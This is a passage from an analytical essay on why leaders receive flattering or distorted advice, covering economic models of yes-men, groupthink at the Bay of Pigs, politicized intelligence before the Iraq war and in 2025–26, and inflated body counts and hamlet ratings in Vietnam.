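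If the leader thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or an echo, agreement should make him 78 percent sure, which isn't enough for him to attack. Disagreement is as informative as it would be from an adviser he knew was honest, since an echo never disagrees.

### Why a good boss may get yes-men

The economist Canice Prendergast argued in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that employers can create yes-men without wanting them. An employer who wants a subordinate to work hard at finding something out needs to reward good answers. If he can judge answers only by his own opinion, he will reward those close to it, which gives the subordinate a reason to find out what the employer thinks.

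Suppose the leader in the example gives his adviser a bonus whenever the adviser's report matches his own hunch. An adviser who guesses gets the bonus half the time. If he studies the enemy and reports honestly, he gets it 62 percent of the time, so the bonus does encourage him to investigate. But if he finds out the leader's hunch, he can get the bonus every time. Studying the enemy improves his chances by 12 percentage points, while studying the leader improves them by 50. A bigger bonus makes both more worthwhile.

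The adviser doesn't need to be certain what the leader thinks. If rumours about the leader's view are accurate more than 62 percent of the time, he does better by reporting the rumoured view whenever it conflicts with his evidence. Even an adviser who was never wrong would lose the bonus 30 percent of the time, because the leader's hunch is wrong that often.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort to keep its workers honest. Bosses are also likely to make more decisions themselves. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and honesty. But presidents reward ministers with access and promotion, and would find it hard to commit to a formula for either.

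Yes-men may be a bigger problem in governments than in the firms Prendergast wrote about. Block (2001) argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that a firm that relies on yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government faces no such check. A government can learn from losing a war, but only after the decision to fight, and it never learns how a war it avoided would have gone.

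Prendergast's theory doesn't explain why so many bosses announce their opinions. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Why Yes Men* that a boss in this theory should hide his view until the last moment, since subordinates can't copy an opinion they don't know. Hanson suggests that bosses have bosses of their own, who take agreement among subordinates as a sign of competence. A head of government has no boss, but voters and allies may judge him the same way, so he may care more about a united cabinet than about hearing what its members know.

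Advisers may also lean towards the leader's view because they expect the leader to reject the option they think is better. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser wants the best of several projects, as the decision-maker does, but places less value than she does on rejecting them all. He may then recommend the project that looks better to her beforehand, even when another would be better for both of them. For example, a general who thinks air strikes would work better than a blockade might still propose the blockade, because he expects the president to reject air strikes and do nothing.

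### Judging advisers by results

A leader could avoid rewarding advisers for repeating the leader's view by waiting to see how events turn out and rewarding those who were right. But Robert Axelrod and Scott Page found that this gives advisers a reason to support plans that usually succeed but occasionally end in disaster, according to *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026).

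Suppose a war has an 80 percent chance of a gain worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of a loss worth 10. On average the country loses 1.2. An adviser who supports the war gains 1 in standing if it goes well and loses 1 if it goes badly, so on average he gains 0.6. He therefore recommends the war even though he expects it to do harm. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, a leader may be unable to tell such an adviser from a wise one even after the war, because a single outcome is little evidence of how likely a disaster was.

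This adviser doesn't have agreement bias as defined here, although Axelrod and Page call him a sycophant, because he would also recommend the war to a leader who opposed it. The leader's rewards have given him a preference gap, with a constant lean towards risky plans. Axelrod also says that Trump and Putin reward advisers who agree with them, and that this probably made the two leaders too optimistic about attacking Iran and Ukraine. That would be ordinary agreement bias, which the model doesn't test.

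Axelrod and Page recommend judging advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning, and requiring discussion of the worst case before a decision. But a leader may find the arguments he already agrees with the most coherent, in which case advisers would still have a reason to repeat his view, the problem Prendergast describes.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the landing after meetings in which his advisers barely challenged the plan. The CIA assumed that old B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that the exiles could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he couldn't suppress uprisings in their support. All three assumptions were wrong. According to *Groupthink*, by the psychologist Irving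 Janis, none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the planners about them.

Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. In his account, they come to share the group's belief in its plan and suppress their own doubts without quite realizing it. Nobody has to pay them to conform, and their silence doesn't come from fear of punishment, as it often does among officials under autocrats.

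But Janis's best evidence about the Bay of Pigs concerns people who knew they disagreed. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, set out strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, but asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a party and told him that "the President has made up his mind. Don't push it any further." Rusk didn't tell the group that three officials outside it, including his own deputy Chester Bowles, opposed the plan.

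Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each one immediately, without asking whether others shared the doubt. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at Kennedy's invitation, but Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions. At the most important meeting, he asked every adviser for a verdict except Schlesinger, whose doubts he knew about.

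The episode involves several failures. The CIA was defending its own plan, which looks more like a preference gap than agreement bias. Schlesinger told Kennedy what he thought, but only in writing, and Kennedy didn't act on it. The advisers who said nothing may have kept quiet out of loyalty or ambition, or because they agreed with the plan. Kennedy also had political reasons to go ahead, since cancelling a plan he had inherited from Eisenhower would have made him look soft on Castro.

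### Later tests of groupthink

Janis developed his theory from well-known fiascos, so he could hardly test it on the same cases. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed the later research and found little support for Janis's central claim that close-knit groups are the most prone to groupthink. A combined analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between how close-knit a group was and how good its decisions were. In several experiments, members of close-knit groups held back less.

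The leader's behaviour mattered more. In most experiments comparing leadership styles, groups whose leader pushed a solution mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer alternatives. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups tended to accept a solution their leader stated early. Their members were complying rather than persuading themselves, since they privately agreed with the solution less than members of other groups did.

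Clark McCauley reached a similar conclusion about the Bay of Pigs when he re-examined Janis's cases in 1989. He found that some advisers had publicly agreed to the invasion, and to escalation in Vietnam, without being convinced. In the other cases he classed as groupthink, the members had come to believe in the policy. A leader may uncover an adviser's private doubts by asking him alone, but not if the adviser has convinced himself.

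In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions using accounts by historians and journalists. Their results supported Janis's division of his cases into good and bad decision-making, and linked groupthink to faulty procedures but not to close-knit groups. The historians and journalists knew how the decisions had turned out, so they may have looked harder for signs of conformity in the failures. Political scientists can also choose details that fit a theory. In *Reluctant Customers*, 't Hart complains that the cases in a later book on presidents and their advisers never depart from the storyline.

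*Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) cites more direct evidence for the incentive that Prendergast described. In a laboratory study by Ethan Burris, superiors gave lower ratings to subordinates who contradicted them with correct information. The paper also cites a 1952 experiment in which only one member of each group knew the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76 percent of groups got the answer right, compared with 36 percent when he was inactive. Asking Schlesinger to speak would have been an easy way to do this.

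Kelman and his colleagues also interviewed twenty heads of American federal agencies and offices, and most said they looked for opposing views before making difficult decisions. But none worked in foreign policy, and executives may say they welcome dissent even if they don't.

### Like-minded advisers

Advisers may also agree with a leader because he chose them for the advice he expected them to give, as in Malis's model. An adviser who has always believed that the enemy bluffs is being sincere, rather than flattering, when he agrees with a president who believes the same.

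In a crisis, whether an adviser is flattering the leader or sincerely agrees with him may hardly affect how sure the leader should be. Even sincere agreement is weak confirmation when the adviser relies on the leader's own assumptions and sources, as with agencies that share a language model. But the remedies differ. A leader can learn more from a flatterer by hiding his own opinion. This wouldn't change the answer of a sincere, like-minded adviser, so to get a different one he has to appoint different people.

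In the earlier example, an honest adviser with independent information would agree with the leader 62 percent of the time. If an adviser agreed 95 percent of the time, that rate alone wouldn't show whether the adviser was flattering the leader or shared the leader's assumptions.

It is easier to tell a sincere adviser from a flatterer when the leader changes his mind, or when a new leader keeps the same adviser. A flatterer's advice changes with the leader's opinion, while a sincere adviser has no reason to change his advice unless the facts change. Robert McNamara's habit of rewriting his memos to match the president's decisions therefore looks like conformity. This test can still mislead, because new evidence may persuade both people, or the adviser may have persuaded the leader.

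Experiments can rule out the selection of like-minded advisers, because the researcher rather than the leader chooses the group. Selection therefore can't explain why the groups in Leana's experiment accepted solutions that many members privately doubted. Her experiment shows that conformity happens, but not how much of the agreement in real cabinets it explains. The presidents in the American meetings described earlier had evidently not chosen only advisers who shared their views on using force.

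In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, Mintz and Wayne (2016) focus mainly on the opposite failure, in which advisers disagree so much that the government can't decide. But their method for telling divided groups from conforming ones could also help show whether advisers were selected because they shared the leader's view or conformed to it later. It compares the options each member considers and the criteria they use. Researchers could make that comparison before and after the advisers learn what the leader thinks. If the advisers' options and criteria already matched, selection would be the better explanation, and if they matched only afterwards, conformity would be. Historians would need dated private notes from several advisers to do this, and most governments don't ask officials to write down an opinion before the leader gives one.

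## Politicized intelligence before wars

Politicization means bending intelligence judgements toward a policy, either because someone above the analysts presses for it or because the analysts anticipate what that person wants. Intelligence agencies should be harder to sway than a single minister, because several people check each judgement and written rules govern how analysts weigh evidence. But leaders choose the heads of these agencies, and analysts usually know which answer their superiors hope for.

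The political scientist Joshua Rovner separates politicization from neglect in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), the thesis behind his book *Fixing the Facts* (2011). Leaders neglect intelligence when they ignore it or pick out the reports they like. Analysts can also make honest mistakes unrelated to policy.

Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent chance that an enemy has a secret weapon, but the leader acts as if the chance were 90 percent. If he neglected the intelligence, the files contain an estimate of 40 percent. If the analysts made an honest mistake or bent their judgement, the files contain an estimate of 90 percent, and a historian has to find out how they arrived at it to tell which happened. Politicization can also do more lasting damage than neglect, because it leaves no sound estimate for the leader to return to if he has second thoughts.

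### From orders to anticipation

The most blatant form of politicization is a demand from senior officials to change a conclusion. In 1969 Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said publicly that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. A paragraph in a draft intelligence estimate contradicted him. After one of Laird's aides pointed this out, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, deleted the paragraph, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a footnote. Rovner thinks such pressure is uncommon because it can cause a scandal if it becomes public.

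A leader can slant intelligence without giving orders by appointing an intelligence chief who already agrees with him. The chief can then promote like-minded people and remove others, so the appointment affects analysts the leader has never met. Dismissals affect even more people, because the remaining staff learn why a colleague was fired.

Repeated questioning is harder to judge, since a leader who asks for better evidence may only be doing his job. But if each round of questions had a 30 percent chance of producing a softer version of an unwelcome finding, a leader who kept asking until he got one would have it within three rounds about two times in three. The best sign of politicization is that he questions only the findings he dislikes. In the 1980s, CIA analysts accused their deputy director, Robert Gates, of sending back drafts that weren't hawkish enough, while his supporters said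 he was demanding better arguments. Rovner uses the dispute to show how hard it is to distinguish politicization from legitimate questioning.

Leaders can also turn to a rival group of analysts. In 1976 President Ford, under attack from the right wing of his party, let a panel of well-known hardliners called Team B challenge the agencies' estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Competition between analysts can be healthy, and Alexander George's system of multiple advocacy depends on something like it, but Ford's panel contained critics from one side only. Rovner argues that by creating the panel, Ford signaled to the agencies which way he expected them to move.

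At the bottom, analysts may anticipate what their superiors want without any order or question from them, much as Prendergast's subordinates study the boss. For example, analysts might have twenty ambiguous reports about an enemy's weapons, ten suggesting that the weapons exist and ten that they don't. If the analysts ask for extra proof only of the ten unwelcome reports, and four pass, the finished estimate will rest on ten reports against four, even though every report is genuine and no one has lied. In *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal* (2015), Rovner warns of a related temptation, "soft politicization", in which officials tone down bad news to keep their access to the leader.

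Like other advisers, analysts sometimes want to promote policies that differ from the leader's. The Middle East Forum, an advocacy group, claims in *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* that analysts wrote the 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme to stop George W. Bush from acting on it. The group says they changed a definition rather than relying on new intelligence. But press reports at the time described intercepted notes by Iranian officials as important new evidence. Richard Betts has observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they simply disagree.

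### Why leaders press agencies they could ignore

No law obliges a president to follow an intelligence estimate, yet leaders risk a scandal to change one. Rovner argues that they do this to persuade other people. Intelligence that seems to back a leader helps him greatly when he has to win over a legislature or the public, because outsiders assume the agencies have secret information and can't check it themselves. Hedged estimates are of little use for this, and open disagreement among agencies is worse.

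Rovner argues that leaders politicize intelligence only when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and some domestic group is strong enough to damage the policy or their careers. In his account, the pressure on intelligence agencies becomes more direct as the commitment and the opposition grow stronger.

His best evidence comes from Lyndon Johnson's treatment of two unwelcome estimates on Vietnam. In 1964 intelligence officials challenged the theory that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. Johnson had avoided a firm commitment and faced little opposition, and the White House ignored them. By 1967 he had staked his presidency on the war and faced a large protest movement, and the White House made the CIA accept the military's lower count of enemy forces. This second case concerns reports on the progress of a war already under way.

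Rovner also tests the idea that politicization happens when agencies work too closely with policymakers. If so, it should have been worse in Britain than in the United States before the Iraq war, because British agencies are more closely tied to policymaking. Another explanation is that agencies give in to pressure because they need political protection. In that case, politicization should have been worse in the United States, where critics blamed the agencies for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rovner finds pressure in both countries and thinks domestic politics explains its timing better than either idea does.

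Rovner's theory rests on six cases, and he finds politicization in five of them. It is therefore hard to tell from these cases how often leaders who have made a public commitment and face strong critics leave the agencies alone. He also limits the theory to democracies. Autocrats have less need to persuade voters, but their officers may have more reason to fear them.

### Iraq, 2002–03

On 26 August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the speech went further than his analysts could support and that he should have told Cheney so. Five weeks later US intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement that Senate Democrats had requested before voting on war. They wrote it in about three weeks, though such estimates often take months.

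The October 2002 US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The CIA thought that some aluminium tubes were parts for uranium centrifuges, but the Energy Department's experts thought they were meant for rockets. A public version released a few days later dropped many of the hedges and didn't name the agencies that disagreed. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

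The Pentagon meanwhile produced its own analysis. Staff under Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, reviewed old reports and claimed to have found a close relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which the CIA doubted. They briefed Tenet in August and White House aides in September, but showed only the aides a slide criticizing the agencies' methods. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called this work inappropriate but not illegal. He noted that people had come to wrongly call all of it the "Office of Special Plans", which was the name of another of Feith's units.

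The most quoted document is the Downing Street memo, which the *Sunday Times* published in 2005. It is the minutes of a meeting that British prime minister Tony Blair held on 23 July 2002. At the meeting, the head of MI6, just back from Washington, reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." This is good evidence that a senior British official thought the Americans were building a case for a decision they had already made. But it is one official's impression in another official's words, and it doesn't describe an order to any analyst. The minutes also record a discussion of what would happen if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction on the first day of a war, so those present evidently believed he had them.

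Four major inquiries examined the prewar intelligence on Iraq. The Senate Intelligence Committee and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb conducted the two American inquiries, and Lord Butler and Sir John Chilcot led the two British ones.

| Inquiry | On the estimates | On pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | Most major judgements overstated the evidence or had no support in it | No evidence that officials tried to coerce analysts on weapons, though leading Democrats on the committee disagreed |
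| Butler, 2004 | The government's public dossier implied firmer intelligence than existed | No evidence of deliberate distortion |
| Robb–Silberman, 2005 | "Dead wrong" in almost all judgements on Iraqi weapons | No analyst reported changing a judgement under pressure, but the climate discouraged scepticism |
| Chilcot, 2016 | Officials presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and nobody challenged flawed assessments | No evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the dossier's text |

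### Why finding no pressure does not settle the matter

Investigators can discover an order by asking the people who received it, but analysts who merely anticipated the answer their superiors wanted have no order to report. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an analyst slanted his judgement. If analysts who had been ordered to do so would deny it 40 percent of the time, and innocent analysts always would, a denial should lower that chance to 29 percent. An analyst who leaned toward the expected answer without an order might deny it 95 percent of the time, because he had never noticed himself doing it. His denial should lower the chance only to 49 percent.

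The Robb-Silberman commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and the Senate committee postponed that subject. In 2008 a majority of the committee concluded that the administration had gone beyond the intelligence when it claimed that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

Some insiders described pressure. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East before the war, wrote in 2006 that analysts had felt a strong wind blowing in one direction and had a natural desire to bend with it.

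Rovner looks first for documents that show pressure. Without them, he requires three other signs together: accusations from more than one source, sudden departures from normal methods, and estimates that hide doubt or disagreement. The published estimate on Iraq clearly hid doubts. Several people made accusations, but the analysts who wrote about weapons mostly denied them. The estimate was written faster than normal practice allowed, but Congress had asked for it at short notice. The American agencies also relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. They hadn't been able to question him properly. Their careless checking of a source whose story was welcome could be a sign of politicization or just bad work.

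Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the US intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, thought honest error explained most of it. Iraq had hidden weapons before, the agencies had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 war, and UN inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq probably had some of the suspected weapons. The CIA yielded least on the supposed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although the administration had pressed it hardest on that question.

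These arguments explain well why analysts believed in the weapons, but less well why their judgements hardened in the second half of 2002, when, as Rovner notes, there was little new information. UN inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles, yet neither government ordered a formal reassessment, which surprised Butler's panel. Blair claimed in the dossier that it was established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons, and Chilcot concluded that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee should have told him that it had not established this. The most likely explanation is that analysts first made an honest mistake, and political pressure and anticipation then removed the doubts that might have exposed it. In *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, a 2014 interview about his book, Rovner describes unrealistic confidence as the typical short-term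 effect of politicization.

Dated drafts from before and after Cheney's speech would be better evidence, as would records of which reports reviewers sent back for more proof. Investigators could also compare subjects on which the leader had taken a public position with those on which he hadn't. In January 2003, for example, the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, warned that Iraq's ethnic and religious groups might fight each other after an invasion. The administration wasn't using that subject to sell the war, and the warning was largely right, but it had little effect on the planning. In Rovner's terms, leaders neglected this intelligence about the occupation, while they politicized the intelligence about weapons.

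### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration put pressure on the people who write intelligence as well as on the content of their reports. The fullest inside account is by Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) uses the term "retaliation" for politicization that targets the people themselves. The administration dismissed her in 2025, so she is not a detached observer. She told PBS News that it targeted her for who she was rather than for anything she had said.

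Early in 2025 Curlee passed on a request from the White House adviser Stephen Miller for an assessment of whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Curlee noticed that the question closely matched the wording of a wartime law the president could use to deport people. The National Intelligence Council concluded that the government wasn't directing the gang. Trump invoked the law anyway. According to Curlee, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chairman to "rethink" the finding. He refused, and in May Gabbard dismissed him and another senior analyst.

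This case fits Rovner's theory well because the president had made a public claim and had to defend it in court. The assessment was about deportation rather than war, but it concerned a government that American forces attacked eight months later.

In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing intelligence, among other things. One of them writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* that he learned of it from a friend who had seen her post on X. The Associated Press found no evidence for the accusations in her memo, according to The Contrarian's *A Farewell Letter to Tulsi Gabbard*. That month the Pentagon also removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Curlee says the reason was that the agency's assessment of damage from the June strikes on Iran contradicted the president. The timing makes this plausible,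 but the Pentagon didn't publicly give that reason.

The administration says it is removing political bias rather than adding it. CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered a review of the agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian election interference, and Curlee grants that the review found real flaws, including a rushed timetable. But correcting a rushed assessment didn't require a criminal referral of the former director who had overseen it, and analysts who heard about the referral could hardly see it as ordinary criticism.

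Dismissals make silence from a leader's analysts less reassuring. Suppose analysts used to warn him whenever they put the chance of disaster above 20 percent, but after the dismissals they do so only above 60 percent. If all chances from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely, the average chance of disaster when they are silent rises from 10 to 30 percent. A leader who hears no warning and feels as safe as before underestimates the danger by two-thirds, although nobody has given him a false report.

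Some testimony suggests that analysts did become more cautious. In a later article for Lawfare, Curlee recalls "reflexive overcompliance" at the CIA in April 2025. Two unnamed officials in an article reposted on Drudge Retort as *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* said that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which left fewer joint assessments on Iran and other subjects. A CIA spokeswoman replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's work. This evidence doesn't show how many warnings analysts chose not to write, and no outsider has been able to compare drafts from before and after the dismissals.

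### Warnings before the attack on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and a more hard-line government took over. Curlee writes that the White House "seemed blindsided" by the closure and the regime's survival. She describes such crises as foreseeable but says "no one was willing to forecast" them.

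According to press reports, several people did forecast them. The most detailed reports are two *Wall Street Journal* articles that cite unnamed sources. Newser's *Top General Warned of Strait Closure Before War* (2026) summarizes the March article. According to that article, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump in several briefings that Iran would use mines, drones and missiles to close the strait. Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably give in first.

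The second article appeared on 25 August. Political Wire's *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026) quotes a passage in which "people familiar with the meeting" said Gabbard had told Trump that killing Khamenei would probably bring a more hard-line regime to power, and that Iran would rush to close the strait. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the same article, adds that Vice President JD Vance argued for negotiating first.

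Gabbard hasn't confirmed this in public. *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump* (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026) covered a Senate hearing on 18 March at which Democrats asked her about it. According to The Daily Beast, she said only that the agencies had provided intelligence on the operation before it began and since. The August article's sources spoke six months into a war that had gone badly, when officials had good reason to want people to know they had warned against it. The two articles may also share sources, so they are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

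The warnings may have been worded more firmly in retrospect. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* notes that before the attack the CIA reportedly thought hardliners "could" replace Khamenei, as one of several possibilities. The risk to the strait, however, was publicly known. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reprinting the *New York Times*, reports that Iran had been threatening for two decades to close it and held publicized live-fire drills in its coastal waters in mid-February.

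In Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, Brian O'Neill uses such reports to argue that the agencies warned Trump but that he preferred people who made the war sound easy. O'Neill therefore rejects the idea of an intelligence failure. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that Iran's forces could be shattered quickly and that its regime might fall. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical." O'Neill uses the term "permission capture" for cases where accurate intelligence loses influence because the president values advice that lets him act. In Rovner's terms, this is closer to neglect than to politicization.

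On the decision to attack, the public record supports O'Neill more than Curlee. If even half of the reporting is right, Trump had heard about both dangers that Curlee thinks surprised him. Rovner's theory also gives a reason to expect Trump to neglect intelligence. Bush had spent months using intelligence to win over Congress and the public, whereas Trump launched a surprise attack with a much smaller public campaign, so he had less need for the agencies to endorse it.

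Curlee may still be right about the warnings that reached Trump in weaker form or not at all. O'Neill himself had warned a year earlier, in Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, about removals and reorganizations at the intelligence agencies. He thinks the agencies are now under pressure and the president also finds agreement elsewhere. Gabbard and Caine were also senior enough to speak to Trump in person, and their reportedly doing so is little evidence of whether a junior analyst would have put the same judgement in writing.

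Both accounts underplay what the military told Trump about managing the risks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Caine and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth repeatedly assured him that they could handle any complications. The New Republic's *Trump Ignored Every Warning He Got on Iran War*, which is based on the same *Journal* article, mentions Caine's warnings but not his reassurances, which makes it look as if Trump simply refused to listen.

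Suppose Trump believed there was a 70 percent chance that Iran would try to close the strait, and a 90 percent chance that the navy could quickly reopen it. He would then have put the chance of a lasting closure at only 7 percent. If the navy's real chance of quickly reopening the strait was 40 percent, the real chance of a lasting closure was 42 percent. He would have heard and believed the warning about Iran and still been badly misinformed. The reassurance about the navy could have been an honest mistake, a hawk's exaggeration or an attempt to please him, and the published accounts don't show which.

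O'Neill proposes that Congress receive a record of the agencies' assessments before any use of force, including their confidence, their dissents and the assumptions behind the plan for success. For Iran, such a record would show whether the written estimates were as clear as the warnings officials now describe, and whether anyone had checked the claim that the military could keep the strait open.

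## Optimistic progress reports during wars

During a war, leaders learn about the fighting from reports by the people responsible for winning it, and these reports are often too hopeful. They can keep leaders from correcting the mistaken estimates that led to the war, even though every battle gives both sides evidence of who is stronger. A leader who believes the reports may send more troops, turn down a settlement he should accept, or expect the next war to be easy.

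In the earlier bargaining example, with even odds and costs of 0.1 for each side, the bargaining range ran from 0.4 to 0.6. If optimistic reports persuade the leader that his chance of winning is 0.64, he will insist on at least 0.54, which leaves less than a third of the range. If they persuade him that it is 0.7, nothing is left, and the war goes on even though the enemy has judged the odds correctly.

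### Small exaggerations add up

Suppose five levels of command, from the company to the headquarters, each inflate the number of villages reported safe by 5 percent. If 100 villages are safe, the leader hears that 128 are. If each level adds 10 percent, the leader hears that 161 are.

Constant exaggeration would do limited harm, because the leader could learn to discount it, and a rise in the reported number would still mean a real improvement. But exaggeration probably grows when a war goes badly, because that is when superiors most want good news. Suppose a count of safe villages passes through five levels of command, and each level inflates it. If the true number falls from 100 to 90 while the inflation at each level grows from 2 to 5 percent, the reported number rises from about 110 to about 115.

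Reports can be too optimistic without anyone deliberately lying. An officer may settle every doubtful case in his own favour, or two units may count the same dead. Under some rulers, officers also exaggerate out of fear.

### Why measured work crowds out the rest

Rewarding people for a measured result can distort their work as well as their reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

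In the model, the employee cares how much he works in total but not how he divides his time between tasks. For a fixed wage, he willingly works a certain amount and divides his time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, each hour the employee moves to that task raises his pay without adding to his total work, so he spends all his time on it.

For example, suppose a battalion commander is willing to work ten hours a day, split between hunting the enemy and protecting villagers, and the value of his work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If he spends five hours on each, the value is 25. If his superiors reward him for enemy dead, he may work twelve hours but spend them all on hunting, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no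 bonus at all.

That result depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. If doing one makes the other easier, as when a patrol both finds guerrillas and reassures villagers, a bonus can help with both. A commander who cares about the villagers also wouldn't abandon them completely. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that such bonuses may do particular harm in large hierarchies, where much of the work is joint and nobody can tell who contributed what.

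An employee can also raise the number without doing the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to the state test. Her cheating and the commander's neglect of the villagers are both examples of metrics gaming, which means improving a measured number without improving what it is meant to measure.

### Counting bodies and hamlets in Vietnam

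American officials knew early that their figures on Vietnam were unreliable. In January 1964 White House aide Michael Forrestal complained that a mechanical system of statistics was giving officials a "grotesquely inaccurate picture." He blamed the old problem of letting the people who ran operations also judge the results, according to a CIA history of policymaking on Vietnam. A month later a senior CIA official in Saigon was shocked to find pessimism even among "those whose job is always to say we are winning."

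From 1965 the American military command in Saigon (MACV) tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so the number of enemy dead, the body count, became the best-known measure of progress. Platoon and company leaders counted bodies after a fight, or guessed when a search was too dangerous, and sent the number up through battalion, brigade and division. In April 1967 MACV's commander, General William Westmoreland, told President Johnson that enemy losses had overtaken replacements in most of the country.

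Officers had an incentive to inflate the body count. Many battalion commanders held their posts for only about six months, and a high count could help them win promotion. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61 percent said that units often inflated the count, and only 2 percent thought it a valid measure of progress. Pentagon analysts estimated the exaggeration at around 30 percent. If five levels of command each added about 5 percent, that would be enough to produce it.

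Pressure for a high body count also changed how some units fought. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. The division explained that many guerrillas carried no weapons and that helicopters had killed many of them at night. But a gap this wide suggests that many of the dead were civilians. If so, the pressure contributed to civilian deaths as well as false reports.

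MACV introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to measure control of the countryside. Every month, American advisers in the districts graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, such as guerrilla attacks, the presence of officials and the state of schools. A computer used the grades to calculate the share of the population that was "relatively secure." A typical adviser graded dozens of hamlets and relied heavily on what the Vietnamese district chief told him, although the grades partly measured how well both men had done their own jobs.

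Even so, the system could show setbacks. The share of the population it rated secure fell from about 67 percent at the end of 1967 to about 60 percent after the Tet Offensive. An outside study in 1968 judged the system broadly sound for following national trends. The system's designers later reduced the advisers' discretion by having them answer factual questions, and a computer calculated the grades from their answers.

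### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

MACV also needed to know the size of the enemy force to judge whether it was wearing the enemy down. In the summer of 1967 it was giving the press a figure of about 299,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought this was far too low, and the agency's analysts came to favour around 500,000.

Much of the difference came from part-time village militias. MACV's own new estimates, with the militias included, ranged from 420,000 to 431,000. Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, wanted to leave the militias out. In a cable on 20 August, he warned that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from such an increase, when the command had been "projecting an image of success."

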